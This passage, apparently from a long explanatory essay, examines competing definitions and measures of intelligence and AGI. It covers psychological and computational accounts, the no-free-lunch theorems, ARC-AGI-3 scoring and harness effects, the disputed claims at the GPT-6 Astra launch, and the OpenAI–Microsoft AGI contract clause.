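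Mitchell and Martha Lewis also tested GPT models on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and told both people and models the new order. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, which suggests the models had relied more on the familiar alphabet than on the analogy.

Her group also tested reasoning models on ConceptARC, a simpler set of grid puzzles based on Chollet's, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When people got the answer right, they gave the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. Some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours, which should have been irrelevant. A score based only on answers would therefore have overestimated how well the models understood the puzzles.

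Scores can also be too low. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes found the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. Psychologists call this the distinction between competence and performance. A baby, for example, may know that a hidden toy still exists but be unable to organise the movements to reach for it.

The models in these experiments, such as GPT-3 and o3, are now old, so current models may not share their failures. Mitchell's main point still applies, because even if a newer model scored perfectly, researchers would have to ask how it reached that score. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she still thought in August 2026 that researchers lacked adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

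### Prediction as a defence

One defence of these tests is that a test is useful if it predicts what a model will do next, whatever is going on inside the model. Psychologists defend IQ tests in much the same way. Ordinary benchmark scores do badly by this standard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of a model that scores 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. The score doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong, and is a poor guide to how it will do on other mathematics tests.

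Zhou and colleagues therefore rated the questions as well as the models. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and several kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A question about Sally looking for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The team then estimated each tested model's ability on each scale from the levels at which that model began to fail.

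In one illustration, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question requires 4. Comparing averages would obscure this, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average requirement is only 1.25.

A program that used these demand levels predicted 15 language models' success on individual questions better than programs that used only the question's text. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it. *Nature* has since published the work, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

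This is a good answer to the claim that test scores for machines mean nothing, but a weaker defence of existing tests. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers say they do. Some require abilities they were not supposed to test, and others have too few easy or hard questions to distinguish between models. The new predictions were also about other benchmark questions, so they don't show how a model will behave over a week of office work. Zhou and colleagues present better benchmark testing as a first step towards predicting that.

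The results also don't support copying a list of human abilities unchanged. Zhou and colleagues started from psychology too, but thought that "working memory" and "processing speed" reveal little about AI systems. Those two areas make up a fifth of the Hendrycks total, and without them GPT-5 would have scored about 63 per cent instead of 57. Zhou's team also added scales that a human IQ test doesn't need, such as one for how unusual a question is, because a model may have seen a common question before.

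## Why no single account covers every case

Zhou's team had to adapt a list of human abilities to suit machines, and most accounts of intelligence need a similar adjustment when researchers apply them to new kinds of system. The table compares the main accounts, and its last column draws on Carnap's criteria: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

| Account | What it explains or defines | One system or a group? | Behaviour or process? | What someone has to choose | Carnap's criteria |
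|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g and the CHC model | How people's test scores go together | Group | Behaviour | The tests and who takes them | Exact, and fruitful for people; leaves out anyone who can't take the tests |
| Mutualism and process overlap theory | What could produce those correlations without a general cause | Group, through processes in each person | Process | Which abilities or processes to include | Not applicable, because these are theories that evidence can refute |
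| Gardner's eight intelligences | Which human abilities are separate | One person | Both | Which skills matter | Familiar abilities, but an inexact list |
| Sternberg's successful intelligence | How people succeed in their own surroundings | One person in a setting | Behaviour | The tasks, and what counts as success | Close to ordinary use, but inexact |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Achieving goals in all computable environments | One system | Behaviour | The reference machine | Exact once someone picks a machine; hard to test |
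| Chollet's definition | Efficiency at learning new skills | One system | Process | The tasks and their value | Useful to test designers; far from ordinary use, since experts score zero |
| Wang's definition | Adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources | One system | Process | What counts as adapting | Excludes calculators, as most people would; gives no score |
| Friston's principle | How living things keep themselves going | One system | Process | The system's boundary and expectations | Exact, but so broad that it covers pendulum clocks |
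| Hendrycks's ten abilities | How close a machine comes to an educated adult | One system | Behaviour | The abilities and their weights | Simple; covers only human abilities |

### Different questions

Some of these accounts don't compete because they describe different things. Suppose everyone suddenly had exactly the abilities of one average woman. Test scores would no longer differ, so there would be nothing to correlate and g would disappear, even though people could still reason, learn languages and plan holidays. Legg and Hutter's measure scores each agent separately, so the woman would keep her old score and everyone else would share it.

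Conversely, if everyone became able to solve much harder problems overnight, with the same gaps between them, their scores on the universal measure would probably rise. But test publishers would reset the average IQ to 100, and g would explain as much of the variance as before, because both depend on differences between people.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that g explains test scores statistically but not psychologically. Someone can therefore accept the statistics of g without having a theory of reasoning.

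Other accounts do compete. Mutualism, process overlap theory and a causal g are rival explanations of the same correlations. Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Wang all define what makes a single system intelligent, and their definitions can give different results for the same system. A huge language model would probably beat the tiny puzzle-solver CompressARC in a wide range of environments, but might score lower on Chollet's formula. Psychologists and computer scientists often talk past each other because they are asking different questions, but that does not explain the disagreements among computer scientists.

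### Banning the word

Perhaps the computer scientists only disagree about a word. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to check in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He starts with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps facing him from the far side, which raises the question of whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means getting behind it. Once somebody separates these two meanings, there is nothing left to argue about.

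Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. To test for this, he bans the word and asks whether the two sides still disagree about any part of the original dispute. If they do, the dispute was about more than words. When the question is "What is X?", he gives each side's definition its own label, such as X₁ and X₂, and looks for disagreements about those.

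Some disputes about intelligence disappear when people stop using the word. Chen imagines a man inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision. The man can now solve many more problems, but Chen thinks he is no more intelligent than before. Bennett, who assesses whole systems, could reply that the man and the robot together are more intelligent. If neither uses the word, they can agree that the pair gets more done and that the man thinks as he always did.

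Legg and Hutter's dispute with Chollet is only partly about how to use the word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter define it as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, while Chollet defines it as efficiency at learning new skills. Both sides could accept that a large language model may have more of the first and CompressARC more of the second. They might still disagree about which better predicts how a system will cope with a job that nobody prepared it for. Researchers could investigate that with approximate measures of each.

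The dispute between mutualism and a causal g has little to do with the meaning of "intelligence". Psychologists could stop using the word and still disagree about whether a larger vocabulary speeds up the growth of reasoning.

Chalmers thinks verbal disputes can matter. Whether an act counts as "torture" may be a question about a word, but the answer can change how people treat the act. The word "intelligence" also carries prestige, as Gardner recognised.

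People can also cheat at the test by replacing the banned word with a synonym. A psychologist who replaces "intelligence" with "general cognitive ability" has clarified little. Read the Sequences, a site that hosts essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends the same kind of ban and warns against inventing a new word for the old idea. It advises describing what can be observed and the mechanisms behind it.

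### The no-free-lunch theorem

A more radical explanation is that researchers can't agree on what general intelligence is because nothing could have it. People who argue this often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s and which Chollet also relied on. Wolpert (2020) summarises them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* as showing that all algorithms perform equally well if every problem is equally likely.

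Suppose a forecaster sees whether it rains on Monday and Tuesday, and has to predict Wednesday. There are eight possible records of wet and dry days over the three days. Whatever happens on Monday and Tuesday, one record has a wet Wednesday and another has a dry one. If all eight records are equally likely, a forecaster who always predicts the same weather as Tuesday will be right half the time, as will one who always predicts a change or one who tosses a coin.

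*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a similar example with eight situations, in which every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly one half. The error is larger when there are more possible answers. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version in which a program recognising ten handwritten digits would be wrong 90 per cent of the time on new examples, however it learned.

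Real programs read handwriting very well because real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. Treating every problem as equally likely means assuming that we can learn nothing about the future from the past. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under that assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

The average also consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to learn. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure pattern by how far a program can shorten the data. At most about two in a million strings of ones and zeros can be shortened by even 20 bits. Data from real problems can usually be shortened far more.

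Goldblum and colleagues also found that very different real problems share some of this structure. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to networks designed to recognise images. The networks learned to make useful predictions, although the pictures looked nothing like photographs. One method can therefore do well on a wide range of real problems, even though no method does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

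Wolpert describes the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a tool for proving other results, and does not claim that it holds for real problems either. Lattimore and Hutter instead give simpler problems more weight, and prove that some algorithm then does better than chance. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be small. Their weighting also requires somebody to choose a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's measure does.

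*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives a version of the theorem that does not depend on averages, in which every learner fails on some tasks where other learners succeed. This rules out a learner that can master everything, but few people mean that by "general". A general practitioner, for example, doesn't have to be able to perform brain surgery.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Two of the best-known people in AI argued about this publicly in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they can't remember enough possible moves. In a longer extract in Fast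 Company (2025), he said people are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many they can't.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also gave more weight to the fact that people had invented chess than to how well they played it.

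In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth colleague argue that people with finite time and memory can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, whatever they could do in principle. They add that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

Neither side's most sweeping argument works. An old laptop with unlimited time and memory could try every possible program until it found one that solved a problem, so what a system could do in principle does not distinguish a brain from a laptop. LeCun is right that people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems, but nearly all the others have no pattern, and people lose little by being unable to solve them. Chess supports his case better, because it has plenty of structure and machines play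 it much better than people do.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we stop using the word "general". Both men accept that people are finite and somewhat specialised, and that they can learn medicine, plumbing or chess. They still disagree about what to build. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, and in his paper he argues for specialised systems because a machine that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

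That argument assumes every task needs its own share of the energy. If the same ability to read helps a machine with both law and medicine, the machine doesn't have to spend energy on it twice. Goldblum and colleagues describe how single kinds of network have replaced many specialised designs, which also suggests much of the learning can be shared. General-purpose language models now score far higher on Chollet's grid puzzles than the specialised programs that won his competitions, though the winners had to run on a small budget.

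Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the goal of general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system would have this if it could learn to outperform people at any important task they do, and could also do useful things they can't. The researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system could be very good at everything computable. But Legg and Hutter offer a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The replacement has a more familiar problem, since somebody has to decide which tasks are important.

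### One kind of thing or many?

LeCun denies that people have general intelligence, but he still thinks a machine can have more intelligence than a person. Other researchers doubt that intelligence can be compared in this way. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the first view realist and the second pluralist.

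In their account, a realist claims that a single universal process makes every intelligent system intelligent, that scientists can discover this process, and that they can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. A pluralist denies all three claims and holds that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in the surroundings in which it developed, and that ranking different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

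Oldenburg and colleagues argue that the two sides look at the same evidence about AI and reach opposite conclusions.

| Subject | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models improve at many tasks | They are approaching a universal intelligence | Developers have succeeded in optimising for their own benchmarks |
| A larger model suddenly shows a new ability | A new kind of reasoning has emerged | A pass mark has made gradual progress look sudden |
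| A model fails at everyday physical reasoning | More data, size or engineering will fix it | The model works in a fundamentally different way from a person |
| The main risk from AI | A superintelligent system pursuing its goals in every domain | Separate harms, such as biased court decisions, lost jobs and misinformation |
| The best way to regulate it | By what a system can do | By how people use it |

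Evidence can settle some of these disagreements. Researchers can check whether a pass mark made an ability look sudden by marking the same answers on a finer scale. Language models' failures on Chollet's puzzles turned out to be temporary, which favours the realists' reading of failures but does not show that people and models solve the puzzles by the same process.

The labels "realist" and "pluralist" also fit arguments better than people. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for intermediate positions, such as believing in a universal process but testing each ability separately because no universal test is practical yet. They count Chollet's ARC puzzles as a realist test and Mitchell's ConceptARC as a pluralist one, although both use the same kind of coloured grids. Chollet himself thinks that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, which a thorough realist would not say.

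One example used to support pluralism is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which direction. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where an animal does better to remember landmarks. A realist can answer that both methods solve the same problem, planning a route. The pluralist replies that "planning a route" is a human description of what the ant does, and that an ant and a person are not solving the same problem.

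Systems that work by different processes can still be compared. A horse and a car move by different means, but we can say which is faster. A hiker with a map who could get home from both the desert and the forest would be a better navigator across those two places than an ant that could get home only from the desert. Ranking becomes difficult when each system can do something the other can't, as with Bennett's crow and language model. Somebody then has to decide how much each task matters, and pluralists are right that there is no natural weighting. The ranking therefore depends on its purpose, though that doesn't make it meaningless.

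Oldenburg and colleagues also raise a serious objection to pluralism. If any strategy that suits a creature's surroundings counts as intelligence, every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would learn more from other properties, such as how efficient, inventive or dangerous to others a system is.

The objection works against pluralists who call every successful strategy intelligent, but pluralists don't have to say that. "Athletic" covers sprinting, gymnastics and weightlifting, which nobody can rank on a single natural scale, yet many people are not athletic. A pluralist could similarly require learning or flexible reasoning, which would exclude the ant's fixed method of getting home. She would then need to explain why those abilities belong together, which again raises the question of how to define intelligence.

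### Giving up on the word

Some people would rather stop looking for a single account of intelligence. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane compares "intelligent" to "moral" and "rational", which we also use to judge how well people think or act. He argues that somebody can think unintelligently and still be thinking, so there are human mental capacities to study but no further thing called intelligence behind them. He concludes that there is no scale of intelligence with David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and no such thing as superintelligence.

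This is why defining intelligence so often turns into an argument about what is worth being good at. We can still make comparisons. Calling someone good at chess is also a judgement, yet chess has a rating system that predicts who will win. We also don't need a complete scale to recognise some differences. If a machine did better than every person at every mental task, we could call it superior to people even if we didn't know how to rank the bacterium.

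In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender argues that the phrase "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced it in a 1955 funding proposal, partly to distinguish their work from the rival field of cybernetics. It now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend products and write text. Bender refuses to define the phrase, and objects that definitions usually rely on human intelligence, which she considers an ill-defined idea based on race science and the belief that one number can represent a person's abilities.

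Her practical advice is good, because a claim about "AI" is easier to check when it names the system. But she also describes these technologies as separate, purpose-built systems, which fits a chess program better than a language model that can translate, do mathematics and interpret pictures. The objection to a single number is a reason to be careful with IQ, but several of the definitions in the table, including Wang's, don't use a single number. Dropping the word would leave most of the factual questions unanswered, as Chalmers's test shows.

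### New attempts at a single definition

Other researchers have kept looking for a definition that covers everything. After comparing six existing ones, Chen concludes that the ability to predict comes closest, but that it leaves out what a system does with its predictions. A gambler who always knew which horse would win but never placed a bet would gain nothing from knowing. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

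Someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit. Chen points out this problem in definitions based on rewards, using the experiment in which children get more marshmallows if they wait. A child who dislikes marshmallows has little reason to wait, however intelligent she is. Chen's own definition would also have trouble with this child unless we knew what she wanted.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) proposes that intelligence is the ability to produce new examples of a concept after seeing some. If judges can't tell a model's pictures from genuine ones by the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, the model is intelligent with respect to that style. Turing's test is a special case in which the concept is human conversation. Pigeons also qualify, because after a few weeks of training they can classify images of breast tissue with up to 95 per cent accuracy. Under this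 definition, whether a system counts as intelligent depends on the choice of concept and judges, and a system can be intelligent with respect to one concept but no others.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, instead measures how much a system can do for its size:

intelligence density = log₂(number of independent outputs) / length of the system's description in bits

A table of the 100 products of single-digit numbers takes about 700 bits to store. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of 100, about 6.6, by those 700 bits gives the table a density of roughly 0.01. A program for long multiplication has a fixed length but can multiply numbers of any size, so its density rises without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says that such a program "knows" multiplication, whereas the table has only memorised some answers. An electronic circuit that adds numbers falls in between,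 because engineers have to make it bigger to handle longer numbers.

Choi's formula captures the difference between having a method and storing answers, which Chollet and Wang also care about. But it gives a short multiplication program a very high score, while Wang would say the program has no intelligence. The score also depends on the range of tasks and on how we describe the system. Under Choi's definition, a brain described by its connections, with speech as its output, is a different system from the same brain described by its molecules. Choi accepts this because, in Choi's view, intelligence is always intelligence about something.

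The new definitions also differ on whether Block's conversation machine is intelligent. Choi calculates that a version storing replies to every possible 100-word conversation would have an intelligence density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, effectively zero. Under Ng's definition, a system that works by memorising can still be intelligent, provided its replies are good enough.

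## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that general intelligence had arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He did not formally declare that OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed it had, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

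Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He also promised 400,000 more chips. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, according to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

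Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also quotes him calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Fortune (2026) reports that he asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, which is a reason to check his claim but doesn't make it false. Marcus was kinder about the model itself, and gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes his view that Astra looked like a genuine advance.

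In a podcast interview before Brockman's briefing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also thought it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the term was less meaningless to a company that needed to raise money. OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

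### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Much of the argument was about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games that ARC Prize had released in March. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A player might press a key, see a shape rotate, and guess that it has to match another shape in the corner. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned.

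ARC Prize measured human performance by testing 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among those who completed it, so it excludes people who gave up.

To score a level, the testers divide the baseline by the model's number of moves and square the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25 per cent. One that takes 50 gets 4 per cent, and the testers stop it there. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves count, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

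The squaring and the zeros for unfinished levels make the scores easy to misread. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, so a score of 50 per cent does not mean that a model is half as good as a typical person.

Models were nowhere near that at first. The best score that *ARC-AGI-3* reported was 0.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In a game with five levels, a model that matched the human baseline on the first level and then got stuck would have scored 6.7 per cent, so these models were making very little progress in the games.

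ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by the next two models to see what was going wrong. The models often noticed what a key did without working out why they might want to press it. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then failed the second level, where the mistake mattered.

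### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses on private games that were harder than the public ones.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought a model might need to explore much more to solve a game. Instead, once a leading model had worked out a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

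Astra also kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it went along. For instance, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" as part of a plan for moving coloured mechanisms in the right order. The shorthand pleased Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world.

Efficiency can be measured in money as well as moves. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

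### What the harness changes

The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move. The model can still see its recent moves and any notes it wrote, but in a long game the oldest moves disappear too. The other harness keeps the reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. This had also raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games.

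There is a good case for the higher score. The human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next and did not have to work out the game again from their notes. OpenAI also uses the same two settings in its ordinary products, so they weren't designed for these games.

That makes the harness different from one that researchers at Duke University built after studying a few of the public games. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at zero on another. ARC Prize had cited this result in March as a reason to keep special harnesses out of its official scores.

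ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows different companies' models to be compared under the same conditions. It now publishes both scores. The lower score depends partly on how well a model selects what to write down, while the higher score is a closer measure of how well the product customers use can learn a game.

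Scores achieved with OpenAI's harness shouldn't be compared with scores achieved without it. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, with a footnote saying that Astra used OpenAI's harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still an eightfold rise. Even 62.7 per cent is probably better than the average person would do, given OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent on easier games. But Astra may not be unique, since TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

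### Any skill, learned as efficiently

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has now done this for one kind of game. When ARC Prize released the test, it said that a top score would not prove AGI, and it maintained that position in September. The test's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of what people learn to do. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

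By this definition, the claim is unproven. Stronger evidence would come from skills that take people months to learn and have no clear end point, such as running a small business or teaching a class. The model would also have to retain what it learned. Forrester notes that when a run ends, Astra loses whatever it worked out during the game.

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the idea of AGI, has a more basic objection. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, by George Musser, reports his view that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first, and would learn better than people do after reading far less than they have. Chollet's formula would lower Astra's score for having read so much, but ARC-AGI-3 would not, because it measures only what happens once the game begins.

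Walsh was sure that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This prediction would be easy to check. Under ARC Prize's definition, one skill that children learn easily and Astra could not learn would refute the claim that general intelligence had arrived.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model could meet this definition and still fail at many things an eight-year-old can do, as long as few people earn a living by doing them.

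OpenAI's launch figures don't show that Astra meets it. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 72.6 per cent on a test of using a computer, compared with Sol's 18.1 and 65.7 per cent. OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison. TNW reports that Astra only equalled Sol on the general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and did worse than Sol on the firm's set of tasks weighted by economic value.

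To settle the matter, researchers would have to choose a representative sample of jobs and compare Astra with the people who do them, over weeks and with little supervision. They would also have to decide whether physical work counts. If it does, a model that only operates a computer is still far from general intelligence.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that "economically valuable" is itself a value judgement, because it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If researchers weighted jobs by pay, for example, an hour of a lawyer's work would count for much more than an hour of a care worker's. Johnson also says that Astra hasn't achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That goes a little too far. Without a stable definition, nobody can say without qualification whether Astra is AGI, but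 anyone can state a definition and test the model against it.

Ben Goertzel, another early champion of AGI, has been using Astra and says it is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. Speed might be enough under the charter, since a worker who does the same job in half the time outperforms the others.

Goertzel's complaint about creativity is harder to reconcile with Astra's work in mathematics. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped lower that figure to 186. He could reply that this improves on an existing line of work, and that a creative system would start a new one.

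### Generality alone

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who sees prediction as the heart of intelligence, thinks AGI arrived years ago. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

Agüera y Arcas separates how many things a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Developers train a language model only to predict the next word, but finishing a sentence may require grammar, history or arithmetic. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a system a much wider range of abilities.

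Musser points out that language and reasoning are separable in people, since brain damage can take away someone's speech and leave their ability to play chess intact. Agüera y Arcas accepts this, but says that language models have no such clean division.

By his definition, Astra is certainly AGI, but so were much weaker models. On that definition, nothing special happened on 3 September, and Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 hardly matters. But a model can take any request without being able to fulfil it. In the spring of 2026, leading models could attempt every one of ARC Prize's games but made almost no progress in them. More test results would not help his case much until he said how well a system has to do and at how many things, which would put the level of ability back in the definition.

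The consultancy Forrester also says that AGI is here. Its definition, published in 2025, requires a system to learn new skills, collaborate and build its own tools. But the first of its four stages, which Forrester says Astra has reached, requires only that a system be effective in a specific domain under close supervision, which does not seem general.

### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful case that AGI had arrived was made by Chen, Belkin and colleagues in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), published seven months before Astra. The four of them work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

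Chen and colleagues start from how people judge a new colleague's general intelligence, which is by accumulating evidence rather than by a single decisive test. They sort that evidence into three tiers. As Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises them, the lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary science, which hardly any human achieves, so it can't be a condition of general intelligence. Leading models had already reached the first two tiers.

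Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disagree in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that the same answer can come from very different processes, and cite a study in which people and language models gave similar ratings of the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back, while the models answered confidently anyway. The three also say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that others have since weakened the definition.

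They support this with Legg and Hutter's definition, an awkward choice because it measures intelligence only by results. Later events have also weakened some of their evidence. They played down AI's successes in mathematics as solutions to isolated problems, some of them merely obscure. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem that had been open for decades.

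Their doubts about the tiers found some support in March 2026, a month after the *Nature* article appeared. We would expect a person with an olympiad gold medal to get past the first level of a simple computer game, but the leading models could hardly do so. The harness caused part of the trouble, and the rest was the familiar problem of construct validity.

Astra has removed that particular counterexample, though Walsh expects people to find others.

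### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, a declaration of AGI would also have had legal consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to sell its technology. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would have lost those rights if OpenAI had achieved AGI.

The charter's definition was too vague for that purpose. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a financial definition the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to check than general intelligence, but whether a program passed would also depend on how many people paid for it and whether competitors gave away something similar.

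In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel verified one, OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 either way. OpenAI's announcement did not say what definition the panel would use.

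The panel never had to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said their definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged, but two months later they rewrote the agreement again. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was dead.

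Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that a journalist at the Astra briefing asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A year earlier, a formal declaration could have cost Microsoft its share of OpenAI's revenue, but by September 2026 it would not have changed either company's rights.

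## Forecasting human-level AI without an agreed definition

Forecasters had been trying to predict when the AGI era would begin for years before Brockman welcomed people to it. They had no agreed definition either, so they usually wrote one into the question, and their answers have depended heavily on the wording.

### Every task or every occupation

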